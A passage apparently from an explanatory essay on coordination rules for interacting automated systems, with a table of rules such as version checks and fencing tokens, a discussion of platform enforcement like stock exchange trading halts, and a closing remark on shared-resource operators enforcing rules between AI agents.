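The rules differ in how many parties have to adopt them before they work.

| Rule | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| Never answer an error with an error | One of the two machines, if it can recognise the error |
| Mark automatic email | Both the sender's and the receiver's programs |
| Version check | The database and every program that writes to it |
| Fencing token | The lock service, the programs and the database |
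| Declared ownership | The platform and every program that changes settings |
| Longer waits between attempts | Most of the programs that share a service |

A company can adopt any of these rules inside its own network. Between companies, some rules work because following them protects a company's income, which is mostly why networks follow the Gao-Rexford conditions for routing. Most other rules need a protocol that everyone uses or a platform that can refuse commands. A protocol alone is weaker, because nobody can force the owner of an old server to install an update. A platform can impose a rule on all the competing firms that use it. American stock exchanges, for instance, halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, which stops every firm's trading programs at once.

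For AI agents with different owners, the most likely enforcer is the operator of the shared resource, such as a booking site or a code repository. The operator can reject a late write without knowing how either agent works. The equivalent at a road junction would be a roadside unit with authority over every company's cars, but few junctions are likely to get one soon.
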